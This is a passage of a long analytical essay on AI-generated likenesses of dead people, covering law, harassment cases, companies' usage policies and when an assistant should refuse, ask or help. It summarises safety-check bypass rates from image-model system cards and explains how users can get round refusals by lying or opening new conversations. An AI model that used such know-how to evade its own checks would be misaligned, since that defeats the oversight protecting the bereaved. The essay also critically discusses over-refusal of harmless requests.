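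Under the guidelines, a provider can also be liable if it fails to act promptly after the person affected sends it initial evidence and proof of identity. According to Xinhua's *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes and other disputes* (2026), people can also seek fast protection when AI content threatens serious and irreversible harm. Both measures would help against a video that is spreading online, but they come too late for a father who has already opened the email.

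A second set of Chinese rules, separate from the July rules on AI companions, covers "digital virtual humans" and was still a draft in August 2026. China's internet regulator consulted on it from 3 April to 6 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China closes consultation on draft Administrative Measures* (2026). In *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* (roughly, "Building a healthy system of governance for digital virtual humans"), published three months later, the law professor Chen Bing (陈, 2026) urged the government to put the rules into effect soon.

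Under one provision of the draft, as CGTN describes it, services should not infringe a dead person's privacy without the relatives' knowledge. This is a weaker condition than requiring their consent. It also would not have protected the mother in Shandong, because the relatives who knew were the ones deceiving her.

The draft is meant for services offered to the public. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of a virtual human as a digital image with features such as a voice, behaviour or personality. A talking video of the mother might fit that definition, but a still image of her in a garden probably wouldn't. Providers would have to set up ways for users and the public to complain. Fines would normally go up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or twice that when a violation endangered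 someone's life or health. A relative might therefore get a service corrected but receive no compensation.

### Why European law mostly leaves out the dead

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over information about themselves, including the right to have it deleted in some circumstances. But as van Kempen and colleagues point out, only the living can use these rights. Member states may make their own rules for the dead, and Denmark protects people's data for ten years after they die.

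Even in Denmark, the brother would have trouble using the GDPR against his sister, because it doesn't apply to purely personal or household activities. The AI company has no such exemption. If the snapshot she uploaded also shows him, the company is handling a living person's data, and he could ask it to delete the file. He would first have to find out she had uploaded it, and deletion wouldn't remove the picture from her phone.

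The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake partly as content that "resembles existing persons". Van Kempen and colleagues take this to exclude imitations of the dead. Some pictures of the dead may still count as deepfakes, because the definition also covers existing objects, places and events. They may also count if they include living people, as when a bride's dead father is added to her wedding photograph.

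The Act would make little difference to either family. Its main requirement for deepfakes is that people who use AI professionally disclose them, and someone making a present for a friend or parent isn't using AI professionally.

### Relatives' own privacy

All these laws are based on the dead person's likeness or data. American courts have also recognised relatives' own privacy interest, which is closer to what a mourner needs.

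Vincent Foster, a lawyer in the Clinton White House, was found dead in a Virginia park in 1993. Several official investigations concluded that he had killed himself. Allan Favish, a California lawyer who doubted this, asked the government for photographs of the scene under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to official records unless an exemption applies. One exemption protects personal privacy. Favish argued that it protected only the person the records were about, so it did not apply after Foster's death.

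In 2004 the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *National Archives and Records Administration v. Favish* and held that the family had its own privacy interest in pictures of a close relative's death. Foster's sister had told the courts that a leaked photograph from the scene gave her nightmares. The court drew on the old custom of letting families control how they bury and mourn their dead, and ruled that Favish needed real evidence of official wrongdoing to overcome the family's interest.

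This reasoning avoids the dispute between Pitcher and Partridge about whether anyone can wrong the dead, because the person with the claim is alive. It also doesn't depend on who owns the photographs, since the government owned these. But the case was about whether officials had to release records. It didn't give Foster's sister a right to sue a private individual who sent her a picture.

*Catsouras v. Department of California Highway Patrol* came closer to that. Nicole Catsouras, who was 18, died in a car crash in October 2006. Two employees of the highway patrol emailed photographs of her body to people outside the agency, and the pictures spread to thousands of websites. Strangers sent them to her family. Her father received one by email with a message, written as if by her, saying that she was still alive.

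A trial judge dismissed the family's case, but in 2010 a California appeal court allowed it to go ahead. The court held that the parents and sisters could sue for invasion of their own privacy and for the distress the employees had caused them. The state later settled for about $2.4 million, which came from the agency where the leak began. The family could not pursue most of the strangers who had sent the emails, because they were anonymous.

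Both cases concerned real photographs of a death. The garden picture shows the mother alive and well, so a court would have to go much further to find that it invaded her son's privacy. The same is true of a cruel picture that shows nothing of the death. If the stranger had sent Nicole's father an AI picture of her smiling, with the same message, he might have found it almost as hard to bear, but it would have revealed nothing private about how she died.

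He would have a better chance if he sued the sender for intentionally causing him severe emotional distress. That claim doesn't depend on whether the dead person was famous, and a private message can be enough. But he would have to find the sender and prove that the conduct was outrageous and that the sender meant to hurt him or recklessly ignored the risk.

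## Whether an assistant can tell a gift from an attack

A court deciding whether someone meant to hurt a bereaved father can read the message he received and question the sender. An assistant has to decide before anyone sends anything, from a few typed lines and perhaps a photograph, though these are sometimes enough to judge what the person intends.

### Pictures made to torment

Jay Slater, 19, disappeared in June 2024 on Tenerife, where he had gone with friends to a music festival. About a month later, searchers found his body in a ravine, and an autopsy concluded that he had died in an accidental fall. The Guardian (2024) reports that strangers sent his mother, Debbie Duncan, mocked-up images, including one of her son being tortured. False stories about a stolen Rolex and a drug cartel also spread. She said she spent the first week in a Tenerife hotel room, looking for him and "getting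 terrorised by trolls". A year later, Padgett's *Online trolls make me lose faith in humanity* reported that she was still dealing with doctored images and campaigning for tougher action against the people who post them.

Nobody has said how the senders made the pictures, and they could have used ordinary editing software. But an assistant could easily judge a request like this. If a user uploads a photograph of a real young man and asks to see him tortured, the assistant should refuse, whoever he is. It wouldn't need to know whether he was dead, which matters because the abuse began while Slater was still missing.

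The videos of Renée Good vary more. The US immigration officer Jonathan Ross killed her in Minneapolis on 7 January 2026. A week later, *Digital desecrations* (Mantzarlis, 2026), an investigation for the publication Indicator, reported more than 20 AI videos impersonating her on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. In one, the fake Good says her pronouns are "was/were" and that it's hard to drive with a splitting headache. Another shows her on the ground with the officer's knee on her neck, imitating George Floyd's murder. Indicator also found dozens of deepfakes of other people who had died tragically, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant and the activist Charlie Kirk.

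TikTok deleted 41 of the 102 videos that Indicator flagged to it and put AI labels on some of the others. Meta said it would review the four it was sent. YouTube decided its three broke no rules but labelled one. The reviewers at these companies had more information than an assistant would, because they could watch the finished videos and a journalist had told them what was wrong. TikTok still left up more than half of the videos it was sent.

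An assistant could easily fail to recognize one of the videos of Good as an attack. She smiles at the camera from the driver's seat, as she does in the familiar footage, then drives off pumping her arm and singing "Ice Ice Baby". A user could describe this as a cheerful woman singing in her car. To see the joke, the assistant would have to know how she died and that the officer worked for an agency called ICE. If its training ended before January 2026, it would know neither fact unless it looked her up.

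### A murdered child who tells his own story

In 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted two-year-old James Bulger from a shopping centre in Merseyside and murdered him. Thirty years later, TikTok accounts were posting videos in which an animated toddler introduced himself as James and described the killing. His mother, Denise Fergus, says in the BBC's *James Bulger's mother criticises 'sick' AI clips of murdered son* that she has no problem with people reporting the case, but objects to "a dead child's face, speaking about what happened to him". Sjöberg reports in *TikTok slammed as AI videos of murder victim go viral* that the clip that upset her most looked very like a real photograph of James, with the lips moving.

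Her husband, Stuart, traced one of the producers, apparently in the Philippines, and asked them to take the videos down. The producer replied that they did "not intend to offend anyone" and had made the videos so that nothing like this would happen again. They also asked him to support and share their page.

This producer may have sincerely wanted to prevent crime, and would have given that reason if an assistant had asked what the video was for. When similar clips appeared in 2025, BBC's *James Bulger's mum seeks AI law to curb clips of murder victims* found that the accounts seemed to be posting them for clicks and money. But a person can want both an audience and fewer murders, and Stuart Fergus himself thought the makers didn't understand the upset they were causing.

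Alison Cope, who shows schools the video in which her murdered son raps about his own killing, could have given the same answer. The two requests would look very similar to an assistant, because each asks for the likeness of a murdered boy or young man to tell the story of the crime as a warning. The main difference is that Cope helped to make her video, while the other mother found hers on the internet.

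YouTube's rule against showing the dead describing their own deaths would therefore protect Fergus but, read literally, would also stop Cope. Jemimah Steinfeld, who runs Index on Censorship, similarly told the BBC that the Bulger clips appeared to be illegal already and that a new law on AI content could catch legitimate videos too. An assistant could make an exception for parents, but it would then have to believe anyone who claimed to be one.

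### A prime minister's dead mother

Satire is harder still, because the maker openly wants to make somebody uncomfortable. On 10 September 2025, ahead of a state election in Bihar, the local unit of India's opposition Congress party posted a 36-second AI video on X in which a man resembling Prime Minister Narendra Modi dreams about his late mother, Heeraben. According to Patna Press' *Patna HC Cracks Down on Congress AI Video Targeting PM Modi’s Mother* (2025), she complains that he made her queue during demonetisation, when his government suddenly withdrew large banknotes. She says he is now playing politics in her name and asks, "How low will you stoop in the name of politics?"

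Ravi Shankar Prasad, a senior politician in Modi's party, the BJP, accused Congress of "making memes of our PM's late mother", and a BJP ally called the video an insult to every mother, according to The Week's *Remove AI video of Modi’s mother from social media*. A BJP worker complained to the Delhi police. NDTV's *Case Filed Over AI-Generated Video By Congress On PM Modi, His Mother* reports that the police registered a case against unnamed people for offences including forgery, defamation and intentional insult.

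Pawan Khera, the party's head of media, saw nothing disrespectful in the clip, because in it "a mother is trying to educate her son to do something right". Another Congress politician, Sukhdev Bhagat, said in Patna Press' *AI Video of PM Modi’s Late Mother Sparks Row* (2025) that the message was that nobody should use Modi's mother in elections. The clip itself uses her that way, but satirists often imitate what they attack, so his defence isn't absurd. OHeraldo's *NDA Hits Out at Congress for Circulating AI-Made Video of PM Modi* says that some Congress insiders thought the timing was poor.

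The timing also came up in the Patna High Court, where Vivekanand Singh had petitioned for the video's removal. His lawyer pointed out that it appeared during *pitru paksha*, a period when Hindus honour their ancestors, while Modi was performing rituals for his mother. LiveLaw's *Patna High Court Directs Removal Of Bihar Congress's AI-Video* (2025) reports that on 17 September two judges told Meta, Google and X not to circulate the clip "until further orders". The party deleted its post.

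According to SCC Online's *AI generated video of PM Modi*, the judges' provisional view was that a constitutional democracy can't tolerate humiliating "a sizeable class of persons". That phrase doesn't fit the clip well, since it was about one man and his mother. The judges' interim order in September stopped the video without finally deciding whether the party had broken the law, and they listed the case again for 15 October 2025.

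The clip carried an "AI GENERATED" mark, according to Supreme Today's *Patna High Court Orders Takedown of AI-Generated Modi Video* (2025). The Indian National Congress has also relied on such marks to defend its AI satire more generally, complaining in *Modi govt's hypocrisy on AI* that the government ordered the deletion of satirical videos that had carried disclaimers throughout. A disclaimer doesn't help much against a charge of insult, though it is a good answer to a charge of forgery.

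An assistant could easily have worked out from this request that Congress wanted to embarrass Modi before an election. But knowing the purpose doesn't settle whether to help, because Modi was both the politician under attack and the mourner.

It may help to ask whether the joke depends on the death. The jokes about Good's "splitting headache" depend on it entirely. The Congress clip is about banknotes and campaigning, and Heeraben could have said most of it while she was alive. Her death still matters because she can't disown the speech, in which Congress borrows her authority over her son. Julie Carpenter, one of six scholars Mantzarlis consulted, says that AI impersonation goes beyond depicting people to "ventriloquizing them" and borrows the authority of their likeness.

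A newspaper cartoonist could have drawn the same dream, and nobody would have mistaken the speech for hers. An assistant could offer to make a cartoon like that instead of a lifelike face and voice. The party could still make its argument, but with less of the authority it borrowed from her, although *pitru paksha* would still be a bad time to publish it. A flat refusal seems worse because politicians often talk about their parents in public, and if opponents can't answer in kind after a parent dies, the politician's family story goes unchallenged.

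### What an assistant can check

An assistant can read some signals for itself and has to take others on trust.

| Signal | What it may reveal | Can the assistant check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the scene | Injury, humiliation or a re-enactment of the death | Yes, it is in the request |
| Manner of death | Whether a harmless-looking detail refers to the death | Often for a named public figure, rarely for a man in a snapshot |
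| Caption or script | Mockery, or opinions the dead person never expressed | Yes, if the user wants it in the picture or video |
| Stated recipient | Whether a mourner will receive it | No |
| Relationship claimed | How well the requester knows the mourner | No, though details can make it more believable |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | Anger, a plan, or a cruder version of the same request | Yes, unless the user starts a new conversation |

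The signals in a request can mislead when the assistant doesn't know how the person died. Suppose a son asks for a picture of his late father, who was known for his terrible driving, grinning beside a car in a ditch. His mother may find it very funny. But if the father died in a car crash, the picture would be cruel, unless the family coped by joking about it. The assistant can't use a snapshot to find out how a private person died, so it would have to ask the son and believe his answer.

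Personal details make a user's claim to be a friend more convincing, but they don't prove it. A friend of the bride will know her father's nickname and what he drank at parties, but so will a harasser who has read the family's public posts mourning him.

Asking what a picture is for is useful even when the assistant can't check the answer, because some answers are more believable than others. If a user says the picture is for a former colleague who "deserves it", the assistant can believe him, because he has little reason to invent a cruel motive. A kind explanation is weaker evidence, because a cruel user has good reason to give one too. Asking therefore works better on people who are careless or haven't thought about the mourner than on people who are prepared to lie.

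If a user's later instructions don't fit the purpose he gave, he may have lied about it. Someone who says he wants a keepsake for his aunt and then asks for blood on her husband's shirt has given the assistant good reason to doubt him.

When a request looks innocent, earlier turns in the conversation are probably the most useful evidence of the user's intent. If a user asks for a mocking caption on a dead child's photograph, is refused, and then asks for a picture of the same child on a swing with no caption, the assistant has good reason to refuse again. Anger alone is weaker evidence. A woman may complain about her brother for half an hour and then ask for a picture of their late mother to send him because she wants to end the quarrel. The assistant could ask her how she thinks he will take it.

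A determined user can avoid this by opening a new conversation. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, that becomes harder, but he can still use another account or another company's tool.

### Refusing the kind and helping the cruel

An assistant can mistakenly refuse the son with the ditch picture or help someone like the people who wrote to Debbie Duncan. Making it stricter reduces the harmful requests it helps with but increases the harmless ones it refuses. Because cruel requests are presumably rare, these mistaken refusals can grow very quickly.

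As a made-up example, suppose people request 100,000 pictures of the dead for mourners, and 100 of these requests are cruel. A caption that makes fun of the death might appear in 40 of the cruel requests, and in 10 of the kind ones because some families joke like that. Refusing all 50 would stop 40 attacks and disappoint 10 families, which seems clearly worthwhile.

A vaguer warning sign, such as a violent death combined with a requester who mentions no connection to the family, might appear in 60 of the cruel requests and 999 (1 per cent) of the kind ones. An assistant that refused every request with this sign would turn away nearly 17 kind people for every cruel one.

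Whether refusing is worth it depends on how much worse it is to help an attacker than to disappoint a friend. If it is ten times as bad, the refusals prevent 600 units of harm and cause 999, so the assistant should help. If it is twenty times as bad, they prevent 1,200, so the assistant should refuse. But if half of the cruel users get their picture somewhere else, the refusals prevent only 600 even at twenty times, and the assistant should help.

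So an assistant has good reason to refuse a request that comes with a mocking caption, but if the warning sign is vague, it's better to ask a question. The 999 kind people can answer in a sentence. Some of the 60 cruel ones will lie and get their picture, though others may reveal their intent. A few of the 999 may also realise that they don't know the family well enough to send anything.

What the picture shows can also affect whether wrongly refusing is worse than wrongly helping. Hardly anyone has a kind reason to want a realistic picture of somebody's missing son being tortured, so refusing does almost no harm. Someone could conceivably use a restored portrait to hurt a widow, but to prevent that, the assistant would have to refuse an enormous number of people who want one for kind reasons.

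### Kind pictures that hurt

Suppose an assistant knew everyone's motives and refused exactly the 100 cruel requests. If one in twenty of the kind pictures upset the mourner, about 5,000 people would still be hurt. The assistant would have spared 100 people out of roughly 5,100, or about 2 per cent. Even if a cruel picture hurts ten times as much as a kind one that upsets the mourner, the refusals would have prevented only about a sixth of the total harm.

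A test of intent would work much better if pictures made with kind intentions hardly ever upset anyone. Nobody has measured how often they do, but the complaints that reach the newspapers suggest the rate isn't negligible. Zelda Williams and the father of the singer Qiao Renliang both objected to videos by people who seem to have meant no harm, so even a perfect test of intent might well have allowed those videos.

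These people don't need to hide anything, so better detection of lies wouldn't catch them. To protect the mourner from them, an assistant has to consider how she will probably react, and some of the same signals help with that. A scene that re-enacts the death will probably hurt her whatever the requester wants. So will a script in which the dead person describes the death, unless she helped to write the script, as Cope did. The requester's relationship to her also matters, more as evidence of what he knows about her than of what he feels.

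Fergus's objection suggests that assistants should be careful with the child's likeness. She could accept strangers telling James's story, but not clips in which he appeared to tell it himself. An assistant could have offered the producer in the Philippines a narrated account with no likeness of the child, without deciding whether to believe that he wanted to warn parents. If he did, the account would still have given the warning, though it might have drawn fewer views. "When you see that image, it stays with you," Fergus told the BBC in 2025. That effect made the clips painful for her and probably also made them popular.

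### When the cruelty comes later

If an assistant refuses to put a mocking caption on the dead child's photograph, the user can still mock the parents. He can ask for a gentle picture of the child, download it and add the caption himself, or he can send the picture unaltered with a cruel message. Akiko Orita, another of the scholars Mantzarlis interviewed, says that desecration can also happen in how people "represent or frame the dead". Orita's example is Rotten.com, a website that showed macabre images of dead and dying people from 1996 to 2012, without using AI.

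The sender can also make a picture cruel by choosing when to send it. A picture of a smiling husband might comfort his widow on an ordinary day but feel like a taunt on the morning his killer goes on trial. And the person who adds the cruelty may not be the person who asked for the picture. If the bride's friend posts the wedding composite publicly, a stranger can copy it and write something vile underneath. Questioning the friend would not have revealed this, because the request was sincere.

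Despite this limit, the earlier refusal still has a point, because it keeps the assistant from doing the cruel part of the work by writing the mocking caption. A user who lies to get a gentle picture does that part himself, and he could usually have done nearly as much damage with the snapshot he uploaded. So with still pictures, the assistant tends to add least to the attacks it can't detect. The torture picture is itself the attack, and the assistant can see what it is making.

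Lifelike video is an exception because it can do harm even when nothing in the scene is cruel. A user might upload a photograph of a young man and ask for a five-second video in which he walks through a front door and says, "Hi Mum, I'm home." A mother whose son works abroad might love it. If her son is dead and a troll sends it to her, it would hurt her more than any snapshot could, even without a message from the troll. An assistant that makes talking videos of private people could at least ask whether the man is alive and whether he or his mother knows about the video, although a troll would say that it was a surprise.

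## What AI companies' rules say, and how each view would answer four requests

A troll who sent a bereaved mother the "Hi Mum, I'm home" video would break the rules of any big AI company whose tool he used. Those rules are much less clear about a friend who sends a picture out of kindness.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) applies to Gemini, and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers its Claude models. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers Grok, the assistant from the company formerly called xAI, and Midjourney's *Community Guidelines* cover its image generator. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* covers posts and messages on its social networks, while its *How to create images and videos of yourself or others* explains who may use a person's face in its AI apps.

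| Company | A real person's likeness | Abuse of other people | The dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity" | Bans threats, intimidation, harassment and defamation | No mention |
| Google | No undisclosed impersonation in order to deceive | Bans harassment, bullying and insults | The impersonation rule covers people "living or dead" |
| Anthropic | No misleading impersonation; disclosed parody, satire and fiction are fine | Bans humiliating people or celebrating their suffering | No mention |
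| SpaceXSI | No deceptive impersonation, and no sexualised, defamatory or false portrayal | Bans harmful or abusive activity, including stalking | No mention |
| Meta | In its AI apps, people choose who may add them to pictures | Bans mocking a death, with less protection for adult public figures | Excludes people who died before 1900; a representative can complain for a dead target |
| Midjourney | No pictures of real people that "could be used" to harass or harm | Bans harassment and abusive prompts | No mention |

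### Rules written with the living in mind

The rules on abuse are enough to stop the mocking caption. They protect the parent, who is alive, so nobody has to decide whether a picture can wrong a dead child. Most of these rules, like the permissive view, depend on whether the user is trying to hurt someone. Midjourney's wording is broader, but the company presumably doesn't apply it literally, because almost any picture of a dead husband could be used to hurt his widow.

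Consent rules are harder to apply to the dead. OpenAI's July 2025 guidance, *Creating images and videos in line with our policies*, prohibits users from editing a picture of "any real individual without their explicit consent". If a dead man has to have agreed while he was alive, the grandson can't even repair the torn portrait. If "individual" means a living person, the rule doesn't protect the dead. Perhaps someone else may consent for him, but the guidance doesn't specify who.

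This rule protects the bride better than it protects her father. She is in the wedding photograph that her friend uploads, so he would need explicit consent from her and every guest in the group to edit it. The rule therefore requires what the second view requires, but only because she happens to be in the photograph. If her friend had put her father on an empty beach instead, the picture would show no living person who could consent.

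OpenAI's main policies, *Usage policies* (2025), set a narrower test. They bar using someone's likeness without consent only where people might be confused about whether it is authentic, and that wording hasn't changed since the policies took effect in October 2025. A repaired portrait would hardly confuse anyone, even if the model has redrawn the face. The wedding picture wouldn't confuse the bride, though it could confuse a grandchild years later.

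For videos, OpenAI briefly relied on the user's word. Under the rules in its *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), published on 23 March, people could turn photographs of family and friends into videos after "attesting that they have consent from people featured". A widow couldn't honestly have attested to this unless her husband had agreed before he died, though users could lie. Photographs of children faced stricter checks, so bereaved parents may have had the most trouble. The company also tried to block public figures who hadn't set up a likeness of themselves in the app, and a singer who had already died couldn't set one up. OpenAI closed Sora on 26 April, less than five weeks after publishing these rules, so there was little time to see how they worked.

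Meta gives living people a lot of control over their likeness. To sign up, a woman photographs herself in the app and chooses who may add her to pictures. Meta notifies her when somebody uses her likeness, and she can delete the result, even if it is an unpublished draft. Meta (2025) compares any extra photographs she uploads with the live ones to check that they show the same person. Nobody can enrol a dead father this way, but a user may not need to, because Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) advertises one-tap restoration of old family photographs and a model that can blend several pictures into one.

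When Meta launched that model on 7 July 2026, users could also tag any adult's public Instagram account and generate pictures of its owner. Owners had to opt out to prevent this, and Meta didn't notify them when somebody used their face. The talent agency CAA called for "clear, documented consent" instead, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature after three days. Neither Meta's opt-out rule nor CAA's consent rule works well for the dead, because a dead man can't stop strangers from using his face or give his own grandson permission to use it.

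Google's is the only AI policy here that mentions dead people, but it bars impersonating them only when the user hides the impersonation and means to deceive. The bride's friend does neither, so this rule doesn't bar the request. Sun would have broken it if he had used a Google tool, however kind his motive, because he secretly played his dead father in a video meant to deceive his grandmother. Google allows exceptions for education, art and benefits to the public, but none of them fits a family secret very well.

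Google also has a complaint form for people whose likeness was generated with its tools without their consent. The form requires a selfie and a check that the person complaining is alive and is the person shown. The singer's parents therefore couldn't use it for a video of their son. The bride could, because her own face is in the wedding picture, and she might get her friend's account blocked.

SpaceXSI's ban on portraying people "in a false light" borrows a term from American privacy law, under which only living people can generally bring such claims. Some other rules would also stop mourners. OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying, so a party may not use its tools to mock a prime minister through his dead mother, and parents may not use them to have their murdered child's voice plead with legislators.

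None of these companies requires users to find out whether the mourner wants the picture. Midjourney comes closest by asking users to "consider how others might view your content", but that is advice about sharing pictures and doesn't stop anyone from making them.

### How OpenAI checks a picture

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on the image model the company released in September, describes how the company applies its rules to each request. A language model first checks the request and refuses it if it breaks the rules. If the request passes, another model, trained to reason about intent and policy, checks the text and any photograph the user has uploaded. The same model then checks the finished picture before the user sees it.

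It helps to look at the text and the photograph together. A portrait of a smiling child is harmless, and "nobody misses you" could be a line from a song, but the words look like an attack when printed across the portrait.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the version called Sunburst, 77.0 per cent of the prompts led to a harmless picture, and the checks blocked another 21.9 per cent. The remaining 1.09 per cent produced a forbidden picture that the user would have seen. The table gives that last figure for Sunburst, another new version called Flare and the previous model, along with the figures for the two categories closest to pictures of the dead.

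| Forbidden pictures that got through | Sunburst | Flare | Images 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| "Other", including fabricated depictions of real people | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |

None of the new versions' rates differs significantly from the old model's. The abuse figures match two and three failures in 118 prompts, so the apparent improvement may be a difference of one picture. The "other" category also includes religious figures and attempts to trick the system, so its rate doesn't show how well the checks catch fabricated pictures of real people, let alone dead ones.

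OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) gives more detail about how well each check worked in the previous model. In its ordinary mode, that model produced 685 forbidden pictures from 3,112 prompts. The image check caught 87.3 per cent of them and the check on the request caught 77.2 per cent. Together they caught 96.1 per cent and missed 27.

The check on the request caught only 60 pictures that the image check had missed. We would expect this if most violations are visible in the picture itself, as gore is. But neither check, nor the automated grader that counted the failures, could find anything wrong with a gentle portrait that somebody means to send with a cruel message, so the failure rate wouldn't include it.

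The tests also can't show how often the system refuses well-meaning people, because every prompt was an attempt to get a forbidden picture. A system that refused everything would get a perfect score. Neither card reports a test of memorial requests. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *The guardrail restrictions are making ChatGPT’s image-generation tools almost useless*, a user complains that the tools sometimes refuse harmless jobs such as improving an image's quality, which is close to what the grandson wants. However, a single complaint doesn't show how common these refusals are.

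This wouldn't be difficult to measure. Testers could write a few hundred ordinary requests for mended portraits, wedding composites and birthday videos, mix in cruel versions of the same requests, and report how many of each kind the system refused. A company that had lowered its failure rate by refusing ordinary requests, such as those from widows, would then have to publish those refusals too.

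### When asking first is worth the trouble

Suppose that a welcome picture does 1 unit of good, an unwelcome one does 4 units of harm, and 90 per cent of mourners would welcome the picture. Sending it without asking then does 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 units of good on average. If the requester asks first, only the mourners who want the picture receive it, so the average good is 0.9 minus the burden of asking. Asking is better if that burden is less than 0.4, the average harm it prevents.

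All these values are invented, and the answer depends heavily on how likely the mourner is to be glad.

| Chance that she will welcome it | Value of sending it unasked | Asking is better if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 95% | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The answer also depends on how bad an unwelcome picture is. If the harm were 10 instead of 4, sending a picture with a 90 per cent chance of a welcome would do more harm than good (0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1), and the requester should ask or give up the idea. If the harm were 1, asking would be worthwhile only if the burden of asking were less than 0.1.

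Asking also spoils the surprise. The earlier calculation about the bride assumed that surprise made a welcome picture half as good again. With a 90 per cent chance of a welcome, giving up the surprise loses 0.45 on average, which alone is more than 0.4. On those figures, a friend who is 90 per cent sure should surprise her. The grandson can probably be even surer about the portrait, so spoiling the surprise even slightly would outweigh the benefit of asking.

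The calculation assumes that the mourner's answer screens out every unwelcome picture and that requesters tell the truth. An assistant is in a worse position because it can question only the requester. If its question stops half of the unwelcome pictures but also puts off one in twenty of the people whose pictures would have been welcome, it prevents 0.2 of harm and loses 0.045 of good. The assistant should then ask, as long as the burden of answering is less than 0.155. If the question stopped only a tenth of the unwelcome pictures, it would prevent 0.04 of harm and still lose 0.045 of good, so the assistant should make the picture without asking.

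Liars reduce the benefit further. If a fifth of the unwelcome pictures came from people who would lie, the question could prevent at most 0.32 of the 0.4, which would still be most of the harm.

### Four requests, three views

The second and third views each have a strict version and a more moderate one, and the difference affects some of the answers.

| Request | Help unless the requester wants to hurt someone | Ask the mourner first | Require the dead person's permission |
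|---|---|---|---|
| Add the bride's father to her wedding photograph | Make it | Make it if she agrees; on the moderate version, let her choose whether to look | Strictly, no; otherwise yes, if someone who knew him well thinks he would have liked it |
| Restore the torn portrait | Restore it | Strictly, ask the grandmother; otherwise restore it | Strictly, no; otherwise yes, because the grandson knows of no objection |
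| Make the dead singer tell his parents he is at peace | Make it, unless the fan plainly doesn't care how they will react | No, unless the parents have invited such videos | No, unless he approved the words himself |
| Put a mocking caption on the dead child's photograph | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Every view leads to refusing the caption, though for different reasons. The permissive view has the best reason, which is that the user wants to hurt a bereaved parent. Someone who objects only that the child never gave permission would also have to object to a loving picture of the child, and has missed what is so bad about this one.

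Only strict interpretations of consent would stop the assistant from restoring the torn portrait, and they are hard to defend when he sat for the photograph and she already knows it. Meta and Google both advertise photo restoration, so they evidently don't interpret consent that strictly.

The permissive view is closer to the other two on the singer's message than it looks in the table. The permissive argument relies on the requester knowing the mourner, so its defenders should be reluctant to help a stranger send anything to the singer's parents, especially if he died by suicide. They could still let the fan make a tribute for other fans, preferably one in which the singer doesn't describe his own death.

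Labelling the message might satisfy several companies' rules. Google's rule allows impersonation that the user discloses, and a prominent label would make it harder to argue that the video could "confuse authenticity" under OpenAI's rule. Neither rule addresses whether the video might horrify the parents even if they believe the label.

The wedding picture is the hardest of the four requests, and the answer depends on facts about the family as much as on the choice of view. If the friend knew the father well, the father loved being photographed, and the bride has said she would like such a picture, only the strict version of the third view counts against it. If her father hated cameras, the moderate version does too, although the bride may still want the picture. If she was secretly afraid of him, the second view protects her, whereas the permissive view leaves the decision to a well-meaning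 friend who doesn't know. An assistant can't settle which view is right, but it can ask the friend about some of these facts.

### Between helping and refusing

A question is useful only if some plausible answer would change what the assistant does. It is hard to think of such an answer for the torn portrait, so the assistant should simply restore it. Nothing the user could say would justify the mocking caption, so there is no point in asking about that. But if the assistant asks the bride's friend whether she has ever talked about pictures like this, he may remember something she said. The fan can say whether he knows the singer's parents or whether they have invited tributes.

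One question is usually enough, and the assistant should accept a sensible answer. A friend will feel vetted if he has to explain how he met the bride, what her father was like and who else will see the picture.

The assistant can also offer a different picture. It could restore the old snapshot of the bride's father so that the friend can frame it beside the wedding photograph. The bride would then have the two pictures together, and neither would falsely show her father at the wedding. Or the assistant could turn the whole scene into a watercolour, which nobody would mistake for a record of the day. A painting might also make a slightly wrong smile easier to forgive, though that is a guess.

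There is some evidence that image systems can change a request without refusing it. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of Images 2.0 to turn forbidden requests into safe ones. In the April tests, 6.7 per cent of the pictures from this mode broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22 per cent in ordinary mode. For a gift, though, the assistant should offer the change openly. A friend who asks for a photograph and gets a watercolour without explanation will think the tool is broken, and he may have good reasons for wanting the photograph.

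The best alternative for the fan is probably a letter to the parents. The assistant could help him write, in his own name, about what their son's songs meant to him. He could truthfully say that he hopes the singer is at peace, instead of having a re-created singer say that he is. The parents could read the letter when they felt able to, and it wouldn't use their son's face or voice.

A label deals with a narrower problem. OpenAI adds a record of origin to each image file and an invisible SynthID watermark to the picture. Software can detect both, but the bride can't see them, and the record in the file won't be on a printed copy. A visible line such as "made with AI from two photographs", even on the back, would help the family more.

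Suggesting that the mourner choose when to look is even less of a burden. The assistant can make the wedding picture and add a sentence recommending the sealed envelope. A troll will ignore the advice, but it helps a friend who has misjudged how the bride will react.

When an assistant declines, it should give the reason. It can refuse the mocking caption in one sentence, saying that the picture would ridicule a child's death and hurt the parents. If it is less sure, giving a reason lets an honest user correct a mistake. The son who wants his father beside a car in a ditch can explain that his father died in hospital, years after his last accident. A liar can learn from the explanation too, which is a reason to keep it short and not to describe a version of the request that would have succeeded. OpenAI lets users appeal when they think it has enforced its policies wrongly, but an appeal may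 be too slow to help a friend who needs the picture by Saturday.

For the wedding picture, the choice among these responses depends on the friend's answer. If he says the bride once wished for such a picture, or that she never has but her husband is sure she'd love it, the assistant should make it and mention the envelope. If he says she still can't look at photographs of her father, the assistant should tell him this probably isn't the right wedding present and offer to restore the snapshot so he has it ready if she ever asks.
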